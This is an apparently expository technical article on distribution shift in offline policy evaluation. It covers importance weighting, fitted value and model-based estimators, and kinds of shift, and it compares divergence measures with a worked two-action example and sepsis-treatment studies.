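# Distribution shift in offline policy evaluation: how it causes error and how it is measured

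## Offline policy evaluation and the ways its data can differ from deployment

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different rule. The rule may be a treatment guideline, a recommender system or a way of choosing advertisements. Testing it on real people can be expensive or dangerous, and a log of past decisions usually exists already, so evaluators use the log instead. But the log contains outcomes only for the decisions that were actually made. Less of it is relevant when the new rule differs more from past practice, or when the setting where the rule will be used differs more from the one where the data were collected.

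For example, doctors treat septic shock, a life-threatening loss of blood pressure during an infection, first with the drug norepinephrine. They may add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when they should. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) derived a rule for this from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. It then estimated how the rule would have performed for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals, though nobody had used the rule to treat them. Clinicians gave vasopressin to 31 percent of these patients; under the rule, 87 percent would have received it. On the study's composite reward scale, the rule's estimated advantage over the clinicians was 31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15 to 52. On a smaller set of 628 California patients, the interval ran from −48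 to 129.

The reliability of such a number depends on how much data the records contain on patients treated as the rule recommends. Here, that data was limited in at least one respect, the timing of treatment. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians also started it at some point, only 338 (14 percent) started it in the hour the rule recommended.

### The task in symbols

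The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the decision-maker takes an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ follows, and the next state comes from a transition distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that depends only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a starting distribution $d_0$. In the vasopressin study, each step is one hour. The state summarizes the patient's measurements and treatment so far, the action is whether to start vasopressin, and the reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

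A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ chose the actions in the logged data, and the target policy $\pi$ is the one being evaluated. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) calls $\pi_b$ the "logging policy", and many authors call $\pi$ the "evaluation policy". A company that randomises its own recommendations knows $\pi_b$ exactly, but in a hospital $\pi_b$ results from the decisions of many clinicians. Nobody wrote down the probabilities of those decisions, so the analyst has to estimate them from the logged data.

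The value of a policy is the expected total reward it earns, as Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, at most 120 in the vasopressin study. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kalimouttou and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 120 hours away counts for about 30 percent of the same reward now. If a process has no fixed end, its effective horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. When $H = 1$, the problem is called a contextual bandit, and the state is usually called the context. A website that picks one article for each visitor is a typical example.

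Much of the theory of distribution shift rests on one further quantity, the occupancy of a policy. It is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. (A process that stops after $H$ steps fits the formula if it then stays forever in an end state with zero reward.) The value equals the average reward under the occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy in the same environment therefore have the same value, and a log whose state-action pairs resemble $d^\pi$ is good for evaluating $\pi$.

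The logged state-action pairs have their own distribution, $d^D$. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes two ways it can arise. Someone may run a behaviour policy and record whole trajectories, as a hospital does, or an idealised sampler may draw each pair independently, including pairs that no trajectory would have reached. Proofs often assume independent draws because they are easier to handle.

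The importance weight, also called the density ratio, is the probability of an observation under the target distribution divided by its probability under the logged one. For a single decision it is $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$, for a whole trajectory it is the product of these ratios over the steps, and for occupancies it is $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$. All three require the logged distribution to have support wherever the target distribution does, meaning that it gives positive probability to everything the target policy would encounter. Where support is missing, the ratio is infinite and the log contains no data. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (2019), Agarwal and Kakade quantify the resulting error for the one-step case. If the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, any estimator can have a bias of order $\varepsilon$, and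 more data of the same kind will not remove it.

### Three ways to use a log

The oldest approach leaves the logged outcomes as they are and changes how much each one counts. *Importance sampling* multiplies the total reward of each trajectory by the trajectory's importance weight and averages the results. *Weighted importance sampling*, which Kalimouttou and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which makes the estimates steadier but adds a small bias. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) explains that decisions matching the recommendation count for more, and the others for less. Reweighting doesn't require guessing the outcomes of actions that nobody took. But when few records match the target policy, a few trajectories carry most of the weight and the estimate has high variance.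 Deterministic target policies are especially hard to evaluate this way. As Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, only sequences in which every action matches such a policy can contribute, and many real treatment rules are deterministic.

A different approach is to fit a value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. Averaging it over starting states and the target policy's first actions gives $J(\pi)$. The standard method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, runs a series of regressions. Each one predicts, from a logged state and action, the reward plus $\gamma$ times the previous regression's estimate for the next state. The next state is in the log, but the estimate has to be for the action the target policy would choose there, which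 may not be the logged action. The fitted function returns a value even if the log has little or no data on that action in similar states. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) work with 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses and describe estimates for rarely given treatments as extrapolations. They add that a search for the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to select these rarely given treatments. A target policy produced by such a search will therefore tend to choose actions whose estimated values are least reliable.

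The remaining family of methods learns a model of the transitions and rewards and runs the target policy inside it. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients at eight hospitals and used it to simulate how patients would fare under different drugs. An unfamiliar treatment can lead to a simulated patient unlike any in the data, and because each simulated state is the input for the next prediction, the simulation can drift further from the data. The simulation lemma bounds the error in value in terms of the errors of single-step predictions. In one check, the researchers inserted repeated steroid doses into the records of very ill patients. The predicted risk of death was 0.38 with one dose and 0.37 with ten, then fell to 0.12 with twenty. A benefit that large, appearing only at the extreme, seems more likely to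 come from extrapolation by the simulator, or by the mortality predictor attached to it, than from the drug.

Methods from different families can be combined. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) group value functions and learned models together as "direct methods" and treat hybrids as a separate class. The best-known hybrid, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a fitted value function and applies importance weights only to the part of the logged reward that the function failed to predict. Researchers also run separate estimators side by side. Pickard and colleagues report both a reweighted estimate and a simulated one, and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence than either alone. That seems right for faults peculiar to one method, but agreement helps much less with a gap in the records, because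 both estimates use the same hospitals' data and so lack the same treatments.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor:

$$p(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Deployment can differ from the log in any of them, and the remedies are not the same.

Replacing $\pi_b$ with $\pi$ changes the action probabilities, which in turn changes the states that follow. Liu and colleagues illustrate both effects with a surgeon's decision to amputate a limb. The record does not show what would have happened without the amputation, and every later entry describes a patient who has lost the limb. In a one-step problem only the difference in actions matters, but over many steps the difference in later states can dominate, since a small change in early decisions may lead to states that the behaviour policy rarely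 visited. Both effects are *policy shift*, meaning that the environment is unchanged and the data differ only because the target policy acts differently.

The starting distribution $d_0$ can change too. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule from California patients, 19 percent of whom were on a ventilator at the onset of shock. The figure was 57 percent in the Pennsylvania data and 1 percent in the Boston data, though differences in how the databases record ventilation probably explain part of these gaps. An estimate made from the Boston records would reflect the wrong mix of patients for Pennsylvania, even if every patient responded to treatment in the same way in both places. This kind of change is called *covariate shift*. An analyst can reweight for it using a sample of the new population's contexts, without any actions or outcomes.

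A change in $P$ is called *dynamics shift*. The same action in the same state now leads to different next states, for example because a hospital has adopted a new antibiotic. In a toy experiment in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent is assessed in an open field where each move covers 0.4 units, then deployed in a field with obstacles where each move covers 0.2. The rewards for given states and actions can also change, and in a one-step problem this is how the environment changes, since there is no next state. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) treats this kind of mismatch as a difference between two decision processes rather than between two samples of data. Weights built from action probabilities cannot correct it, because the log contains no observations from the new process.

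Time alone can produce such a change. Agarwal and Kakade stress that evaluation estimates what would have happened if the target policy had been in use when the data were collected. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that standard estimators' results apply to the future only if the distributions of contexts and rewards stay the same. The vasopressin records run from 2008 to 2023, so practice may have changed even within the log.

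The terms for these shifts are not standardized, and "covariate shift" is used least consistently. In statistics it means that the distribution of a model's inputs changes while the distribution of the output, given the inputs, stays the same. Papers on offline policy evaluation differ on what counts as an input. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, treat the context as the input, so the term refers to a new population. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses it the same way. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019), it means the ratio between the distributions of states that two policies visit, which is a consequence of policy shift. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) applies it only to the change in action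 probabilities, with the contexts held fixed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, where they separate "policy shift" from "context distribution shift" and call the combination "general covariate shift". From here on, covariate shift means only a change in contexts or starting states, and policy shift means any change that results from the target policy's different choices, including changes in later states.

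Dynamics shift is also easy to confuse with *dynamics-model error*, the gap between a learned model's next-state predictions and the true transitions in the logged environment. Dynamics shift is a change in the environment itself, and it would spoil the forecast of even a model that had learned the old environment perfectly. More logged data can reduce the error of a flexible enough model, at least for the states and actions that the log covers, but it does nothing about the shift. Pickard and colleagues ran a robustness test that addresses only model error. They planned treatments with a version of their simulator from 40 percent of the way through training and scored the plans with a later version. Their method kept its advantage, and they conclude that the advantage does not come from exploiting a shared model. That conclusion looks too strong, because both versions learned from the same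 patients in the same training run and may well share their mistakes. The test does not cover dynamics shift because neither version was trained on data from a hospital where patients respond differently.

Hidden confounding causes error with or without distribution shift. If doctors chose treatments based on something the records omit, the log gives a misleading picture of what those treatments do. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain away their mortality result only if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45 percent.

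### A running example

Several later calculations use the same example with two actions. In every state, the behaviour policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, while the target policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Support is complete because the behaviour policy can take either action in every state. The importance weight of a single decision is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.556$ if the logged action is action 1 and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ if it is action 2.

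## Distances between the logged and target distributions

The two importance weights in the running example fully describe how its policies differ. A real problem has a weight for every state-action pair, and analysts usually want to summarize them in a single number. Several such measures are in common use, and the choice of measure can change which of two target policies is further from the log.

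In the formulas, $P$ is the target distribution, $Q$ is the logged distribution, and $w = p/q$ is the importance weight. $P$ and $Q$ may be distributions of actions in one state, distributions of whole trajectories, or occupancies. In the running example, $P = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$ in every state, so a calculation for one state holds for all.

### Distances built from probabilities and their ratios

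*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$. In the example it is $\tfrac12(0.4+0.4) = 0.4$, because 40 percent of all decisions would have to move from action 1 to action 2 to turn the behaviour policy into the target policy. Total variation is symmetric and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no support in common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean rewards under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most this amount. In a one-step problem, an evaluator who reported the log's uncorrected average reward would therefore be off by at most 0.4, apart from sampling noise. Some papers omit the half, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), which makes the value in the example 0.8.

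The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the weight under the target distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

In this example, the KL divergence is $0.5\ln 0.556 + 0.5\ln 5 = 0.511$. It is not symmetric, and swapping the policies gives $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.368$.

The choice of direction matters most when support is missing. KL(target, behaviour) is infinite if the target policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes. KL(behaviour, target) is infinite if the behaviour policy takes an action that the target policy never takes, which is harmless for evaluation because those records get a weight of zero. If the behaviour policy always takes action 1 and the target policy chooses evenly between two actions, KL(behaviour, target) is only 0.69, although the log contains no data on the action that the target policy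 takes half the time. Only KL(target, behaviour) is therefore useful for detecting missing data. Both directions limit the total variation through Pinsker's inequality, which in the half-sum convention is $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the running example, the limit is 0.505 from KL(target, behaviour) and 0.429 from KL(behaviour, target), and the true total variation is 0.4.

The *chi-square divergence* depends on squared weights:

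$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)} = \mathbb{E}_Q[w^2] - 1.$$

The chi-square divergence is the variance of the weights, so it is the natural measure for reweighted estimates. In the example, the mean squared weight is $0.9 \times 0.556^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2 = 2.78$, and subtracting 1 gives a chi-square of 1.78. Action 2 contributes 2.5 of the 2.78, although it makes up a tenth of the log. Swapping the logging and target policies lowers the divergence to 0.64.

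The *Rényi divergence of order 2* is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, or 1.02 in the example. It belongs to a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x p(x)^\alpha q(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Van Erven and Harremoës explain that the Rényi divergence equals KL(target, behaviour) at order 1 (taken as a limit) and the logarithm of the largest weight at order infinity. It never falls as the order rises, because higher orders give large weights more influence. In the example, it is 0.511 at order 1, 1.02 at order 2 and 1.61 at order infinity. Published figures are not always directly comparable. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, Del Col and Restelli, 2022) uses the name "Rényi divergence" for the quantity before the logarithm is taken, so it would report 2.78 where others report 1.02.

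The order-2 divergence can be converted into an effective sample size, the number of unweighted samples that would give about the same precision. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that the ratio of effective to actual sample size approaches $\exp(-D_2)$ as the sample grows. This is 0.36 in the example, so 1,000 logged decisions give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. They also prove that adding features to the data never decreases $D_2$. A hospital that adds the day of admission to its records can therefore increase the measured shift, even if the day is unrelated to recovery.

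The *maximum density ratio* is the largest weight, which is 5 in the example and 1.8 with the policies swapped. It depends only on the action with that weight, even if both policies rarely take it.

When the target policy takes an action with no support in the log, KL(target, behaviour), chi-square, order-2 Rényi and the maximum ratio are all infinite, while total variation stays finite. Estimates computed from the log can still be finite. Take again the behaviour policy that always chooses action 1 and the target policy that chooses evenly, a case that van Erven and Harremoës use to distinguish two versions of the formula. Every logged weight is 0.5, so the mean squared weight is 0.25, and subtracting one gives a chi-square estimate of −0.75. The error is easy to spot here because chi-square cannot be negative and the weights should average 1, not 0.5. If only 3 percent of the target policy's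 choices lacked support, the weights would average 0.97, a difference that could easily be due to sampling noise.

### Why the rankings differ

Two more pairs of policies show how much the measures can differ. In the "rare action" pair, the behaviour policy takes action 2 once in a thousand decisions and the target policy takes it once in twenty. In the "wider doses" pair, both policies draw a drug dose from a normal distribution with the same mean, but the target policy's standard deviation is 1.5 times as large.

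| Distance | Running example | Rare action | Wider doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.049 | 0.19 |
| KL(target, behaviour) | 0.511 | 0.148 | 0.220 |
| KL(behaviour, target) | 0.368 | 0.046 | 0.128 |
| Chi-square | 1.78 | 2.40 | infinite |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.02 | 1.22 | infinite |
| Maximum ratio | 5 | 50 | infinite |

The running example has the largest shift of the three by total variation and both KL divergences, but the smallest by chi-square, order-2 Rényi and the maximum ratio. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, traces the difference to how each measure handles extreme weights. Squaring lets rare, very large weights dominate, while a logarithm dampens them. In general $\exp(\mathrm{KL}) \le \chi^2 + 1$, and the gap between the two sides can be arbitrarily large.

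The infinite values for the wider doses do not come from missing support, since both policies can give any dose. They arise because the target policy's extreme doses become relatively more common the further out one goes. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, point out that the maximum ratio is infinite for any normal target distribution with a larger variance than the logged one. They regard it as too restrictive to insist on a finite maximum, and ask only for a finite order-2 divergence. The formula in van Erven and Harremoës shows that this holds when the target variance is less than twice the logged variance, and $1.5^2 = 2.25$ just exceeds the limit. (Metelli and colleagues print the condition as $\sigma_P < 2\sigma_Q$, which is right only if $\sigma$ stands for the variance.)

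Both rankings are valid because total variation limits the bias from using the log uncorrected, while chi-square describes the noise from reweighting it. For the rare action, with rewards between 0 and 1, the plain average of the log is biased by at most 0.049. The variance bound of Metelli and colleagues, the mean squared weight divided by the number of records, limits the standard deviation of a reweighted estimate from 1,000 records to 0.058. At that sample size, reweighting may therefore cause more error than the shift. With 100,000 records, the limit on the standard deviation falls to 0.006, while the bias of the plain average stays the same.

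The maximum ratio matters mostly for small logs. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) bounds the error of a weighted average with two terms. The first is proportional to the maximum ratio and shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. The second grows with the square root of the mean squared weight and shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 records and 95 percent confidence, the first term is about 0.012 in the running example and the second is 0.143. For the rare action, they are 0.123 and 0.158.

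Published rules also differ on how much data importance sampling needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q))$ samples are necessary and sufficient. KL divergence adds up over independent decisions, so ten decisions in the running example have a divergence of 5.11 and require roughly 165 trajectories under this rule. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a requirement of about the chi-square divergence, or about 27,000 for the same ten decisions, for accuracy over all functions whose mean square under the logged distribution is finite. The requirements differ because the two rules guarantee accuracy in different senses and for different classes of function. The guarantee for the smaller sample is also weaker. In the version of the theorem that *Beyond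 exponential tilting* restates, one term of the error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes sixteen times as much data. An analyst who wants a variance-based confidence interval should probably plan for the larger figure.

### Distances that take account of similarity

All the values so far would be the same whether action 2 were a slightly higher dose of the same drug or a different drug altogether. To tell these cases apart, a distance needs information about which actions or states are alike. *Integral probability metrics* include it through a class of functions $\mathcal F$:

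$$\gamma_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right|.$$

An integral probability metric is the largest difference in mean that any function in a chosen class can have between the two distributions. If the class contains the reward function, the error in mean reward cannot exceed the metric. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence. The φ-divergences are based on probability ratios and include KL and chi-square. Total variation's class contains all functions within a fixed range, however jagged, so it does not account for similarity between points.

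The *Wasserstein distance* uses functions that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. An equivalent definition is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For quantities on a line, such as doses, it is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. If the mean reward $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

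$$\left|\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\right| \le L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

Suppose action 1 in the running example is a dose of 10 units and action 2 a dose of 12, and that one extra unit changes the mean reward by at most 0.05. Forty percent of the probability must move 2 units, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.8 and the mean reward can differ by at most $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$. If we know only the total variation and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4. If action 2 is a dose of 40 units instead, the Wasserstein distance is 12 and its bound is 0.6, which is looser than the total variation bound. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) notes that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different points are one unit apart.

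The tighter bound holds only if $L$ is large enough. If the drug becomes toxic at 11 units and the mean reward drops from 1 to 0 between the two doses, the true difference is 0.4, ten times what the bound allowed. The correct $L$ is then at least 0.5, and with that value the bound returns to 0.4. Over many steps, the value function has to be smooth, and it includes all later consequences of a state. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), on when to trust a learned model of the environment, calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable", because nearby states can have very different values if the value function jumps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) assumes that a single constant holds for every policy under consideration. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025), on automated bidding for advertisements,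 the constant in front of the Wasserstein distance grows with the square root of the length of the bidding sequence.

Assuming smoothness can also make up for missing support, which reweighting cannot do. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part the log can identify and a part from contexts where the behaviour policy never takes the target policy's action. For the second part, they assume that the mean outcome is Lipschitz in the context, with constant $L$, and compute the highest and lowest values consistent with the nearest logged cases. Suppose the target policy gives a drug to every patient, but 20 percent of patients belong to a group that never received it in the log, and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Without further assumptions, the target policy's value is uncertain by 0.2. If the mean outcome changes by at most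 0.01 per year of age, and every patient in the group is within 5 years of a treated one, the uncertainty is at most 0.02, apart from estimation error. They stress that the choice of covariates and of the distance between them should come from domain knowledge, and suggest varying $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it. This is sensible, because the log cannot be used to check whether the outcome stays smooth where there is no data.

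*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) replaces physical distance with a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two points are. For independent draws $x, x'$ from $P$ and $y, y'$ from $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If the kernel gives identical actions a score of 1 and different actions a score of 0, the MMD in the running example is 0.57. If the two actions are close substitutes with a score of 0.9, the MMD is 0.18. The difference in mean reward is at most the MMD times the norm of the reward function in the space of functions that the kernel generates. This norm replaces $L$ but is harder to interpret, because few clinicians could say whether a treatment effect has a norm of 2 or 20.

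Wasserstein distance and MMD are both symmetric and remain finite when supports do not overlap. Sriperumbudur and colleagues count this as an advantage over the φ-divergences. The advantage is clear for Wasserstein distance, which grows with the gap between the policies' actions. If the behaviour policy always gives 10 units, a target policy that always gives 10.1 is at distance 0.1 and one that always gives 60 is at distance 50, whereas total variation is 1 in both cases. MMD has this advantage only for small gaps. With a Gaussian kernel one unit wide, it is about 0.10 for a gap of 0.1 units but 1.41 for gaps of both 5 and 50 units.

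The similarity can even come from a trained network. To fit a dynamics model, Liu and colleagues take patients whose treatment has matched the target policy so far and split them by whether their next treatment also matches. They measure an integral probability metric between the two groups' states and add it to the model's prediction errors to bound the squared error in value. They compare the states in a representation that the network learns, and they require this representation to be reversible because the network could otherwise make the distance zero by mapping every patient to the same point.

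### Distance between policies and distance between occupancies

All these distances can be computed between action probabilities in a state or between occupancies, and over many steps the two results can differ greatly. Suppose a process begins at a fork where the behaviour policy goes left and the target policy goes right. The two branches never meet, and the policies are identical after the fork. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fork accounts for 1 percent of discounted time, so the total variation between the policies, averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits, is 0.01. The total variation between their state occupancies is 0.99, because the fork is the only state they share.

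This is the worst case possible. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that, for state occupancies,

$$\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi}, d^{\pi_b}) \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_b}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

When the policies disagree over actions at a step, the probability sent to different next states is at most the size of the disagreement, but it may stay displaced for the rest of the effective horizon. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in the bound is 99, and the fork example meets the bound exactly. Small disagreements at every step can have a similar effect. If the behaviour policy always stays in one state and the target policy permanently leaves it with probability 0.01 per step, the target policy spends about half of its discounted time in states the log does not contain.

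Two policies can also differ greatly and still have the same value. If they differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, and have no actions in common there, the largest total variation in any state is 1, yet their occupancies and values are identical. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) criticises an earlier bound because states that are hardly ever visited can make it large.

Two policies can differ in every state and still spend the same long-run share of time in each one. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the states form a circle. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with a fixed probability and otherwise counterclockwise, and the target policy swaps the two probabilities. If the fixed probability is 0.9, the total variation distance between the policies is 0.8 in every state, but by symmetry their long-run state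 distributions are the same. When rewards depend only on the state, the log's long-run average reward therefore equals the target policy's. The variance of the trajectory weights still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A distance between policies is a poor guide to evaluation error unless one also knows which states the policies visit. Experiments on imitation learning suggest the same. In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) trained policies to copy an expert's actions in simulated walking and running tasks. When an expert had also collected the states, policies that disagreed less with the expert on those states performed clearly better. When weaker policies had collected the states, this relationship was much weaker. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the distribution of logged states and that of the expert's own states. They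 prove that this difference limits the gap between disagreement on the logged states and disagreement on the expert's states. Because the proof gives only an upper limit, it is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it.

Occupancy distances are more relevant to evaluation error than distances between policies, but they are harder to obtain. An analyst who has both policies can compute the distance between them exactly in any state, but the target policy's occupancy also depends on how the environment responds, which the analyst has to estimate from the same log. The right-hand column of the table lists what each distance requires once the distributions are chosen.

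| Distance | Type of error bound | What must be known |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Difference in mean reward for any reward with a known range; drift of state occupancies | Both sets of probabilities and the range of the reward |
| KL(target, behaviour) | Approximate sample size for importance sampling; difference in mean reward, through Pinsker's inequality | The weights, averaged over the target distribution |
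| KL(behaviour, target) | Difference in mean reward, through Pinsker's inequality | The weights, averaged over the logged distribution |
| Chi-square | Variance of a reweighted estimate | The mean squared weight, and assurance that support is complete |
| Rényi, order 2 | Variance of a reweighted estimate; effective sample size | Same as for chi-square |
| Maximum density ratio | High-probability bounds on a reweighted estimate, mainly for small samples | A ceiling on the weight everywhere, including cases absent from the log |
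| Wasserstein distance | Difference in mean reward or value for Lipschitz functions | Both distributions, a distance between points and the Lipschitz constant |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Difference in mean reward or value for functions with a bounded kernel norm | Both distributions, a kernel and a limit on the norm |

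## Importance weighting and the growth of variance

For $n$ logged observations $x_i$ with rewards $r_i$, the importance-weighted estimate of the mean reward under the target distribution is

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,r_i, \qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Its average over possible logs is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w\,r]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x),$$

which is the target policy's mean reward, so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation needs $q(x)>0$ wherever $p(x)>0$, which is the support condition.

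Suppose that in the running example action 1 succeeds 60 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 80 percent of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The target policy's value is then 0.70, while the log's average reward is 0.62. The weighted rewards have an expected average of $0.9\times0.556\times0.6+0.1\times5\times0.8=0.70$.

For whole trajectories, the starting distribution and the transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both $p$ and $q$. The weight is then the product of the action ratios $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$, so the analyst needs no model of the environment. If the behaviour policy is estimated, its errors also multiply across steps. When the estimated probability of the logged action is 10 percent too low at each of ten steps, the trajectory's weight is 2.9 times its correct value.

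### The variance of a weighted estimate

Because the weights average 1 under the logged distribution, their variance is the chi-square divergence, as expanding its definition shows:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{(p-q)^2}{q}=\sum_x\frac{p^2}{q}-2\sum_x p+\sum_x q=\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]-1.$$

If rewards never exceed $R$ in absolute value, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2r^2]}{n}\le\frac{R^2\,(1+\chi^2)}{n}.$$

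With 1,000 decisions from the running example and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most $\sqrt{2.78/1000}=0.053$. Metelli and colleagues turn the variance bound into a lower confidence limit without further assumptions about the weights. In this example, the 95 percent limit is 0.23 below the estimate.

Much of this variance comes from chance differences in how often each action appears in the log. Even if both actions always earned 1, the weighted estimate would have variance $1.78/n$, because action 2 might make up 9 percent of one log and 11 percent of another.

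### Ten decisions instead of one

In the running example, the behaviour and target policies each use the same action probabilities in every state, so the weights at different steps are independent and the mean of their squared product is the product of their mean squares. Over $H$ steps, the mean squared weight is therefore $(1+\chi^2)^H$. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to explain why long sequences are hard to reweight in fields from chemistry to climate science. For ten steps, the mean squared weight is about 27,350, calculated from the unrounded value of $1+\chi^2 \approx 2.78$.

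A log of 100,000 ten-step episodes then provides roughly as much information as $100{,}000/27{,}350\approx4$ episodes collected under the target policy. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the estimate's standard deviation is 0.52, while guessing 0.5 without using the data gives an error of at most 0.5.

The average does not show how unevenly the weight is spread across episodes. The target policy takes action 2 at least five times in 62 percent of its episodes. Only 0.16 percent of logged episodes are like that, so about 160 episodes in a log of 100,000 have to represent most of what the target policy does. The variance depends mostly on even rarer episodes, those with eight or more uses of action 2, which contribute 93 percent of the mean squared weight but occur about once in 2.7 million logged episodes. A log of 100,000 will almost certainly contain none.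 The sample variance of its weights will then be much lower than the true variance, and with positive rewards the estimate will usually be too low. In the rare log that contains such an episode, the estimate will be far too high.

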